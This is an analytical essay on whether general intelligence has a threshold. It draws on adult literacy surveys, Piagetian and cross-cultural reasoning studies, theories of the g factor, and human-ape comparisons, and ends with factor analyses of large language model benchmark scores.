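Patel used a literacy survey to challenge Deutsch's view that all people are universal explainers. Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans had scored at the survey's lowest level, which Patel took to mean that they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a few people have brain damage that limits what they can learn, but that if the share was 24 per cent, the obstacle was "definitely software". He thought these people lacked a skill they could learn if they wanted to enough. He gave the example of some of his relatives, who had never wished to speak a certain foreign language but learned it quickly when they had to migrate.

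But a trait can be common and still be largely inborn. The shortest quarter of adults, for example, are short mostly because of their genes. Patel also said that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some feature the twins share, and so treat them alike at a crucial age. He didn't say what the feature was, so this is hard to test. Even if Patel is right that genes influence IQ scores, that doesn't show that low scorers lack a faculty other people have.

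### What the lowest level means

Patel's figure comes from the National Adult Literacy Survey of 1992, which gave everyday reading and arithmetic tasks to a large sample of American adults. Many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip or find the time of a meeting on a form. A quarter of those at this level were immigrants, who may still have been learning English, and 19 per cent had trouble seeing print. On the prose scale, 21 per cent of adults were at the lowest level, and about a fifth of those, or about 4 per cent of all adults, got every prose task wrong. This is far fewer than Patel's figure suggests.

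The survey scored people from 0 to 500 and divided the scale into five levels. Kolstad explains in *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* that the boundaries between levels depend on how often someone must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. The survey required 80 per cent, which for an average prose task takes a score of 269, although anyone above 225 would succeed more than half the time. If the survey had required 65 per cent, as the national tests of American schoolchildren did, the top of the lowest level would have dropped from 225 to 202, and many adults would have moved up a level without reading any better.

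None of the survey's 165 tasks had a score at which the chance of success jumped from near zero to near certainty. Such a jump would appear if some people could do a task and others couldn't. Even on the task that best separated strong and weak readers, people scoring from about 250 to 350 sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This fits the continuum view, though a task that draws on several skills could blur a real threshold in one of them.

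### The 2023 survey

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a successor to this survey for adults aged 16 to 65. Its *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* sets the standard at 67 per cent, so a person whose score equals a task's difficulty will complete it about two times in three. Someone who scores 300 in literacy has a 95 per cent chance of completing a task of difficulty 250 and a 28 per cent chance at 350.

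The table shows average results for 31 countries and economies, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal in a changing situation with no ready method, so it is the closest of the three skills to general reasoning.

| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
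| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | (no such level) |

Adults who score below Level 1 in problem solving can still understand very simple problems, which typically take a single step, and can work on them with explicit help.

Language makes a large difference to the literacy scores. People born in the country to native-born parents averaged 267. Immigrants who spoke the country's language at home averaged 243, and those who didn't averaged 204, which is lower by most of a proficiency level (though the groups may also differ in other ways). But language explains only part of the low scores. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 31 per cent of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy, including only 1.6 percentage points who couldn't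 take the test because of a language barrier. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* puts the share among native-born adults at 27 per cent.

Most of these adults understand what they read, at least a sentence at a time. Weak readers in the survey judge whether sentences make sense, and the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* finds that someone in the middle of Level 1 answers about nine in ten correctly. Only the very lowest scorers, at about 55 per cent, do little better than guessing. The rest mostly lack speed and reliability. Among adults with low skills, 36 per cent are weak in literacy or numeracy but not both.

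The share of low scorers can also change quickly. It rose by more than ten percentage points in about a decade in seven countries, including Hungary and the Slovak Republic, where ageing and migration explain almost none of the rise. The exact figures are uncertain because the OECD changed parts of the test during that time, but a population's genes can't have changed that fast.

### Piaget's last stage

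Most of these tasks need some reading or arithmetic, so a poor score may be weak evidence of poor reasoning. Piaget's last stage, formal operations, is the ability to reason systematically about hypotheses, which is closer to what Patel and Deutsch were arguing about. In one of his tasks, a teenager gets some string and several weights and has to find out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. The answer is the length of the string, but to show this you have to change one thing at a time. Many teenagers change the length and the weight together and then attribute the difference to the weight.

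Piaget thought most people could reason formally by about 15. Later researchers found that many couldn't. In a large British survey that Shayer and Wylam published in 1978, only about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds showed even the early form of this reasoning. Kuhn and colleagues (1977) tested adolescents and adults in the United States, and found that about 30 per cent of the adults fully succeeded and about 15 per cent showed no sign of formal reasoning. Over half were in between, which makes it hard to use the stage as a dividing line.

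Piaget revised his account in 1972, noting that his original subjects had come from some of the better schools in Geneva. In *Evolution of intelligence in adolescence and young adulthood*, he described the generality of the reasoning people acquire between 12 and 15 as an important and poorly understood problem. He considered that some teenagers might develop late because they lacked the intellectual stimulation that formal thought needs, in a passage quoted in *Psychoanalytic Perspectives on Puberty and Adolescence*. But he preferred the explanation that everyone reaches formal thought by about 20, in different fields depending on their talents and work. For example, a mechanic might test hypotheses about an engine well but fail the pendulum task.

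De Lisi and Staudt (1980) found some support for this among American students of physics, politics and English, who did best on a formal reasoning task from their own subject. The idea preserves Piaget's claim that all normal adults reach the last stage, but if a person can test hypotheses only about engines, it is not obvious why we should call the ability general.

### Familiar problems and short lessons

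A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how much people's reasoning depends on the material. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets this right, and most of the people tested have been university students.

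Griggs and Cox (1982) changed the rule in Wason's selection task to "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19". Each of the four cards now showed either a person's drink or a person's age. Nearly three quarters of their students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the abstract version. So failure on an abstract test can't show that someone lacks general reasoning, unless nearly all students lack it.

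The beer result could also support the opposite conclusion. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that the problem triggers a specialised mental mechanism for detecting cheats. If she is right, people may succeed with familiar material by using the kind of special-purpose skill that advocates of the threshold view contrast with general intelligence. The two versions also differ in logic, since people must judge whether a rule is true in one and find who is breaking it in the other. The beer result shows that people can do more than the abstract puzzle suggests, but it doesn't show that they do it by general reasoning.

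Teaching is a better test, because a person who lacks a capacity shouldn't acquire it from a few hints. Danner and Day (1977) gave students aged 10, 13 and 17 a series of problems similar to the pendulum task, with prompts along the way about how to compare things fairly. The two older groups improved a lot, so many teenagers who fail such tasks are close to being able to do them. The 10-year-olds improved little, which suggests that some of what the task needs takes longer to develop.

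### Luria's farmers

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan to study how people without schooling reason. He told villagers that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. A typical answer was that the villager had never been there and couldn't say. Luria also showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. Many refused to leave out the log, because the tools are useless without wood.

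In Luria's sorting tests, 21 of 26 unschooled peasants grouped objects only by how people use them together. All 12 young people with a year or two of school grouped them by category. He concluded that schooling and collective farming had changed the way people think. If he was right, many adults in history lacked a kind of reasoning that a modern child learns in a couple of years.

But the farmers who wouldn't answer were reasoning too. One said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but he hadn't seen one himself and so couldn't say. That is a sound inference from a general rule about evidence, though not the inference Luria asked for. The farmers also had good reason to be careful with educated strangers, since the Soviet state was forcing peasants into collective farms at the time. The samples were small, and the villagers who went to school or joined the collective farms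 may have differed from the others to begin with.

Later researchers found similar answers elsewhere, along with better evidence of their causes. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner reported in 1977 that unschooled villagers in Liberia and Mexico often did little better than chance on such problems, but were nearly always right when they justified an answer by what the question said. Scribner and Michael Cole then studied the Vai people of Liberia, who learn their own script outside school. Knowing the script did little to improve this kind of reasoning, but going to school helped, especially when people had to explain their answers. In another Liberian study, farmers kept sorting objects by use, putting a knife with an orange, for example, until a researcher asked how a fool would do it. They promptly sorted everything into categories like food and tools.

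Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) found that unschooled adults in Brazil relied much more on the facts stated in a problem when asked to imagine that those facts came from another planet. A one-sentence instruction can't create a new mental ability, so the adults probably could already reason this way but hadn't realized that the question called for it.

### What a year of school adds

The best estimate of what schooling does to IQ is a meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), which covers more than 600,000 people. People who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies with one of these designs:

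| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores who left school at different ages | 1.2 |
| People before and after a law raised the leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of a school-entry cut-off | 5.2 |

The average effect was about 3.4 points per extra year of school. Each study measured this in people who already had some schooling or had just started, so we can't multiply the average by 12 and conclude that 12 years add 41 points.

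It is also unclear whether the extra points reflect higher general ability or better specific skills. In 2015, Ritchie and two other colleagues studied a group of Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, and found that education was associated with better scores on particular tests but not with a higher general factor. School may therefore teach many separate skills, including taking hypothetical problems seriously, without changing the general factor that the tests share.

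### Missing, untaught or overloaded

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a quarter of the population lacks the capacity for general reasoning. Most low scorers understand sentences, many are competent in one of the areas tested, and hints and schooling help. A much smaller group could still lack something important, especially among people who fail nearly every task, but failing every task on one occasion doesn't show that.

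Lack of teaching explains Luria's results well, but it is a less convincing explanation in countries where nearly everyone goes to school. The OECD found low literacy or numeracy in 54 per cent of adults who hadn't completed upper secondary school, but also in 16 per cent of those with a degree or similar qualification. The gap doesn't show how much education helps, because people who find reasoning difficult may leave school earlier.

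A third possibility is that people differ in how much they can hold in mind at once. The OECD notes that readers who have to work at each word have less working memory left for the meaning. Highly educated people have limits too. Halford and colleagues (2005) asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. The participants' accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and at five they were guessing.

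A difference of degree like this can look like a difference in kind. Suppose one person keeps track of each step in a problem 95 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and a single slip ruins the answer. If slips are independent, the first person would solve a ten-step problem about 60 per cent of the time and the second about 11 per cent.

| Steps | 95% per step | 80% per step |
|---|---|---|
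| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |

A teacher who set only ten-step problems might conclude that the second person can't reason, though both do the same thing at every step.

I suspect most low scores come from a mix of poor teaching and limited working memory, but the studies so far don't show how much each contributes. A better experiment would recruit adults who score low in their first language and can see the page clearly, teach them a method such as changing one thing at a time, and test them weeks later on unfamiliar problems of different lengths, giving half of them pencil and paper.

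| If the obstacle is | After teaching, they should |
|---|---|
| A missing capacity | Repeat the taught examples but fail even short new problems, with or without paper |
| An untaught skill | Solve new problems about as well as other people |
| Limited working memory | Solve short new problems, fail long ones, and do much better with paper |

The spread of results would matter as much as the average. If some people gained a lot, others gained nothing, and few fell in between, and if the people who gained nothing were the same in every subject, that would be real evidence of a dividing line among adults.

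## Could all people have passed a threshold that test scores cannot show?

Even perfect tests of adults would not reveal a threshold that everyone has crossed. Suppose some mental process adds 40 marks to everyone's score on a reasoning test. The average also rises by 40, so everyone stays the same distance from it. IQs and the correlations between tests don't change, because both depend only on those distances. A psychologist could learn a lot from these scores about why some people reason better than others without detecting the process they all share.

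In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that psychology was split between researchers who studied how minds work and those who studied how minds differ, and that the two groups hardly spoke. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues think this is still true (*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, 2017). For example, we learn almost nothing about how anyone chooses a chess move from knowing that some players are better because they have trained more. Similarly, we can infer little from a smooth spread of IQs about whether all brains share a mechanism for general intelligence.

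### Growing up and being clever for your age

Early intelligence tests gave children a mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same score. IQ was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100. An eight-year-old with an IQ of 100 and a ten-year-old with an IQ of 80 therefore both have a mental age of eight. Alfred Binet, who devised the scale, treated two such children as equally intelligent.

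Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, argues that differences in intelligence between children of the same age are different in kind from the changes that come with age. In his theory, children of the same age differ in intelligence because their brains process information at different speeds, and each child's speed stays the same throughout childhood. As children grow, their executive functions develop instead. These are the mental controls that keep a goal in mind, suppress a wrong response or switch between tasks.

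This may be true even though children's reactions get faster as they grow up, because a reaction-time task also requires choosing a response. When Anderson and his colleagues compared children aged 7 and 11, the older ones seemed to process information faster only in the version of the task where choosing was hard. Inspection time, the shortest glimpse someone needs to tell which of two lines is longer, depends less on such choices. Anderson found that in children it was more closely related to IQ, while reaction time was more closely related to mental age.

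If Anderson is right, all children might acquire some form of mental control that makes general reasoning possible, and their adult IQs would mostly reflect how fast they can use it. But his theory doesn't require a sudden change, and executive functions could improve a little every year. He also admits that many psychologists remain unconvinced, because no task measures only speed or only control.

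### One cause or many

Whether the general factor is compatible with a hidden threshold depends partly on what produces it. Traditionally, it is attributed to a single cause. Van der Maas and colleagues compare test scores on this view to the readings of cheap thermometers, which rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature. They add that psychologists still don't agree on what the cause is after a century of research. A single cause would be compatible with a threshold. For example, a car either has an engine or doesn't, even though engines vary smoothly in power. But a single cause gives no particular reason to expect a threshold.

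Godfrey Thomson proposed another answer in 1916, that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. Any two tests will share some of these. If each uses 40 independent and equally important processes, and they share 20, their scores will correlate at 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A mind that gained one more process would improve only slightly, and only on some tests, which makes a threshold unlikely unless one process matters far more than the rest.

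Krakauer points out that in theories like Thomson's, the general factor is a statistic but not a cause. Thomson's critics reply that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, which is odd if a high loading comes from using many processes.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 van der Maas and other colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities become correlated because each helps the others develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other. As van der Maas and colleagues set it out, the growth of ability *i* is

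aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where *x* is the current level of an ability, *a* sets how fast it grows, *K* is the level it would reach alone and *M* is how much help it gets from each other ability. Growth stops when this equals zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability's final level is its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. The final levels therefore correlate even if the limits are unrelated. For two abilities that help each other with strength *c*, and whose limits are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation is 2c/(1 + c²), or 0.55 when *c* is 0.3.

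Some direct evidence supports mutualism. Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed people aged 14 to 25 in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). Those who started out better in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other, which mutualism predicts and a single common cause does not. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

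Mutualism leaves more room for a threshold than Thomson's theory does. Suppose a mind has 11 abilities, each of which would reach a level of 10 alone and gets help of strength *c* from each of the other ten. The final level of each is then 10/(1 − 10c):

| Strength of help (c) | Final level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | no limit |

The arithmetic is the same as for ideas that lead to further ideas. The 2006 model assumes that the strength of help is the same for everyone. Two species could therefore differ slightly in *c* and enormously in ability, while members of the same species varied smoothly. But the numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows how close human or ape minds are to the critical value, if there is one. Van der Maas and colleagues call the model "overly simplistic".

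They also describe a related network whose elements, such as facts and strategies, are each either right or wrong and tend to match the elements they are connected to. When the connections are weak, the distribution of people's scores has one peak. It has two when the connections are strong, because nearly all of a person's elements are then either right or wrong. They expect two peaks only where children start with a misconception, as in conservation problems, and not for most abilities.

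### Bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a version of Thomson's idea in which some processes matter much more than others. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) explains that specialised processes can make up for one another, so someone with a poor memory for shapes might describe the shapes in words. But a weakness in a general process, such as ignoring distractions, limits performance however strong the other processes are.

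Suppose a problem needs three processes, two of which work 90 per cent of the time. The chance of solving it might be the average of the three rates if strengths make up for weaknesses, but it is the product of the rates if all three processes have to work.

| How often the third process works | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 8% |
| 50% | 77% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% |

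When the third process works just 10 per cent of the time, perfecting the other two raises the product only from 8 to 10 per cent. Repairing the third raises it to 73 per cent, and the same gain applies to every problem that depends on these three processes. One change could improve many abilities at once, which might look like the arrival of general intelligence. All humans could have this repair and still differ smoothly in how well each process works.

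The improvement is large, but it isn't necessarily sudden. In the table, each ten-point improvement in the third process adds about eight points to the product. The change would be sudden only if the process appeared all at once or the problem required some minimum, such as holding four things in mind together. Process overlap theory also limits how general the change could be. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) explains that, in this theory, no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

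So far the evidence for these bottlenecks is weak. Frischkorn and von Bastian reanalysed tests of 237 young adults and found that people who responded faster in general reasoned somewhat better, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.36. The specific abilities to ignore distractions, switch tasks and clear outdated information from memory had only small and inconsistent links with reasoning. This is a problem for process overlap theory as an account of why adults differ, but less so for the idea of a shared threshold, because nearly all the participants had finished secondary school and may have had no serious bottleneck. The analysis also added the effects of the processes, although the theory multiplies them.

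### A difference in kind from other apes

If all people are on one side of a threshold, other apes may be on the other. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to describe the difference between human and animal minds as one of degree. They locate the break in higher-order relational reasoning, the ability to compare relations rather than objects, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. But they describe the gap as a difference in how closely minds approximate a system that reasons with symbols, so even on their account minds can be more or less close to such a system.

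The linguist Noam Chomsky has proposed a sharper break. He thinks language depends on an operation that joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. For example, it combines "ate" with "marshmallows" and then combines the result with "Wendy". Because an operation either can or can't work on its own results, Chomsky suggests that a single mutation might have produced it. This would be a threshold in mechanism, like Turing-completeness.

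Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report two difficulties for this idea. Some features of language are useful even when only partly present, so language could have evolved in stages. People also struggle with sentences like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. If humans do have an unlimited operation, they have too little memory to use much of it.

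The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, argues that the gap between humans and other animals looks sharp only because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are extinct. In the same way, if all adults between 150 and 180 centimetres tall disappeared, the rest would seem to fall into two kinds. Suddendorf also thinks it is too early to conclude that a single trait explains the whole gap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions another possibility, that each of the traits involved can be found in other species but only humans have all of them.

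### More of the same

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the whole difference between human minds and those of other animals to information capacity, or how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They argue that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times the size of other great apes' brains, and most regions of the cortex have expanded, including the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was different in kind. Discover Magazine's *The long journey to complex thought* objects that neuron count doesn't adequately explain human thought, and that some regions grew more than others.

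In support of their theory, Cantlon and Piantadosi cite simple tasks on which species differ greatly. In one, an animal sees three objects and gets food for choosing the odd one out:

| | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Children aged 6 | 96 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. All the primates eventually learned the rule, so the difference looks like one of degree. But some of the children's advantage may come from language, since chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" also do better at comparing relations.

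Yet Cantlon and Piantadosi don't expect ability to rise smoothly with capacity. A creature that can remember only three items in a row can see ABA or BAB, but it can't discover that AB repeats, because that takes at least four. An ideal learner they simulated could rarely find a rule shorter than the sequence itself until its memory held more than four or five items, so with less memory it usually had to memorise the sequence. A small increase in memory would therefore take a learner past a threshold in ability without any new mechanism.

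Real animals don't show such a clean break. Baboons can reproduce sequences of four locations better than chance, and chimpanzees that had practised recalling the positions of numerals for a year did about as well as people when there were five numerals. Macaques can learn to organise symbols in the nested way that people prefer, but they need more training. Cantlon and Piantadosi caution that people may not differ from one another in the same way that species do.

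### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence, they should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did 16 tasks over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others were about people, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on a few tasks.

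| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to the cup that hides a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that children use these skills to acquire other distinctively human abilities. They doubt that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop many of those abilities.

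Much of the social gap comes from one task, solving a problem after a demonstration, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better at working out hidden physical causes, such as what made a noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much more general than a talent for imitation.

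The equal scores on physical tasks are also weaker evidence than they seem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, so a general advantage might appear only after that. The battery also may not measure general ability well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) used nearly the same tasks and found that monkeys did about as well as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens.

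### Would AI make the same leap?

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, recently in evolutionary terms, and only the human line has produced physics and spacecraft. Some people conclude that a modest change to a brain can enormously increase its abilities, and that a modest change to an AI system might do the same. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives two replies.

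Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science, and it isn't clear that early humans were much better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids. Scientific ability may have been a side effect, and side effects can appear erratically. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on skills such as mathematics and programming. AI Impacts infers that someone who had bred apes for human-like abilities could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable, without a sudden leap to human ability at the end.

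This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that partial progress was possible. If apes lack some process that science requires, breeding them for science might achieve little until that process appeared. The reply is also weaker for learning speed, which would have been useful to almost any animal. AI Impacts says its view could change if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for. Learning a rule in a tenth as many trials might qualify, if the difference isn't mostly an effect of language.

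AI Impacts also replies that much of human success may belong to groups rather than individuals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich likewise argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that people owe their achievements to sharing information across communities and generations. If each generation invents ten techniques and passes on 90 per cent of all it knows, the stock of techniques will level off at 100. If each passes on 99 per cent, the stock will level off at 1,000, although nobody has become more inventive.

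Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people and given years of language training still don't learn what a human child learns. In one study, a child and a bonobo had similar language experience from early infancy. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. Some biological difference had to come first, but it may have been much smaller than the gap between a stone tool and a spacecraft suggests. Language models start with a large part of the written record of human culture, so to the extent that culture caused the human leap, they have already benefited from it.

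AI Impacts also considers the argument that if tripling the size of a brain did so much, adding computing power could do the same for AI. It replies that if adding hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would be using a lot of it before AI got near human level. A jump would require adding hardware to suddenly become a cheap way to improve AI, perhaps because someone found a new algorithm that made better use of it.

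It is unclear what a "sudden" change in evolution would correspond to in AI. A change that took 100,000 years would look abrupt in the fossil record but would span about 4,000 human generations. Developers would have plenty of warning if each generation corresponds to a new AI model, but very little if it corresponds to one training step.

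## Do AI systems have a general factor like the one found in people?

Psychologists find the general factor by comparing people's scores on many tests. Researchers can now do the same with AI, because developers have released thousands of language models and tested them on the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers). Researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test.

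Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-copies and kept 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores.

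Later analyses found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in six domains, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models.

The factor may be stronger in models partly because people get tired and lose concentration, which adds random variation to their scores and weakens the correlations between them. The models also took very long tests, with a median of 300 questions, and longer tests reduce random variation. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. Ilić and Gignac also used no spatial tests, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor. But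 even the verbal tests in the Wechsler batteries, also a narrow set, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

Below the general factor, the structure of AI abilities looks less like that of human abilities. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the scores. The structure that did fit had only one group below the general factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

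In AI systems, as in people, a strong general factor doesn't imply high scores. The 591 models averaged 49 per cent across the 12 tests, and only 18 per cent on a set of grade-school word problems. A group of weak systems can have a strong general factor, so finding one is not evidence that any of them has crossed a threshold.

### Newer models are better at everything

Suppose developers release two models in each of three years, with these invented scores:

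| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

In every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. But across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and law scores is 0.92, because the newer models are better at both. When a psychologist tests a thousand adults in the same year, improvement from one year to the next can't inflate the correlation.

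Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from this effect. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component captured 90 per cent of the variation, though this method tends to give higher figures than factor analysis. Krakauer then subtracted from each score the score expected for the model's release date, and the share fell to 77 per cent. In the invented example, the same step would leave only a negative correlation. So improvement over time doesn't explain everything that real models' scores have in common.

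Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Models released | Number of models | Share captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

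Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the developers used the same approach, training larger models on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. Then developers began to specialise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024 and outperformed other models by more on hard mathematics and science than on general knowledge.

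The last figure rests on only four models, so it is too uncertain to support much of this account. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change statistically. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60 per cent of the variance on average, so 64 per cent is very weak evidence about whether these models have a general factor.

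The tests may also have become too easy to separate the best models, which scored above 90 per cent on many benchmarks. Fogarty and Stankov made the same point about using moderate weights to rank weightlifters. Haznitrama and colleagues' figure of 75 per cent suggests that the general factor is still strong, though some of it presumably comes from newer models being better at everything.

### What the factor might be measuring

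Models could also resemble one another because of how companies make them. As Krakauer points out, most language models learn from much the same internet text, and developers work to raise their scores on the same benchmarks. If every developer prepares its models for the same benchmarks, and some have more money and data, scores on different benchmarks will rise and fall together even if the skills are separate.

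Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size, usually measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's parameter count and its score on the general factor, so parameter count accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in scores. But the amount of training data matters too. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that the common factor across benchmarks may simply be the computing power used in training, which depends on both parameter count and the amount of data.

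A general ability is no less general when we know what causes it, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. If extra computing power makes a model better at law, chemistry and programming together, its general ability has improved, and researchers understand the reason better than psychologists understand the cause of *g*. The objection is more serious if the model learns each subject separately. Extra training would then be like extra years at school, which can raise someone's marks in every subject without improving any ability that the subjects share.

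Researchers also can't draw a representative sample of models, as psychologists can of adults, because nobody has defined the population of models. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 on one public leaderboard, many of them versions of a few originals. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in private tests. So the size of the factor depends partly on which models researchers include.

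Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by removing the first component from the five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. The average would be about −0.25 whatever the models were like, because the component weights the five tests about equally, and removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. The average is therefore little evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

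### General ability or accumulated achievement

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. They take intelligence to mean solving new problems, but a model trained on much of the internet may have had similar questions to a benchmark's in its training data. They therefore call the factor "artificial general ability", which is meant to cover both.

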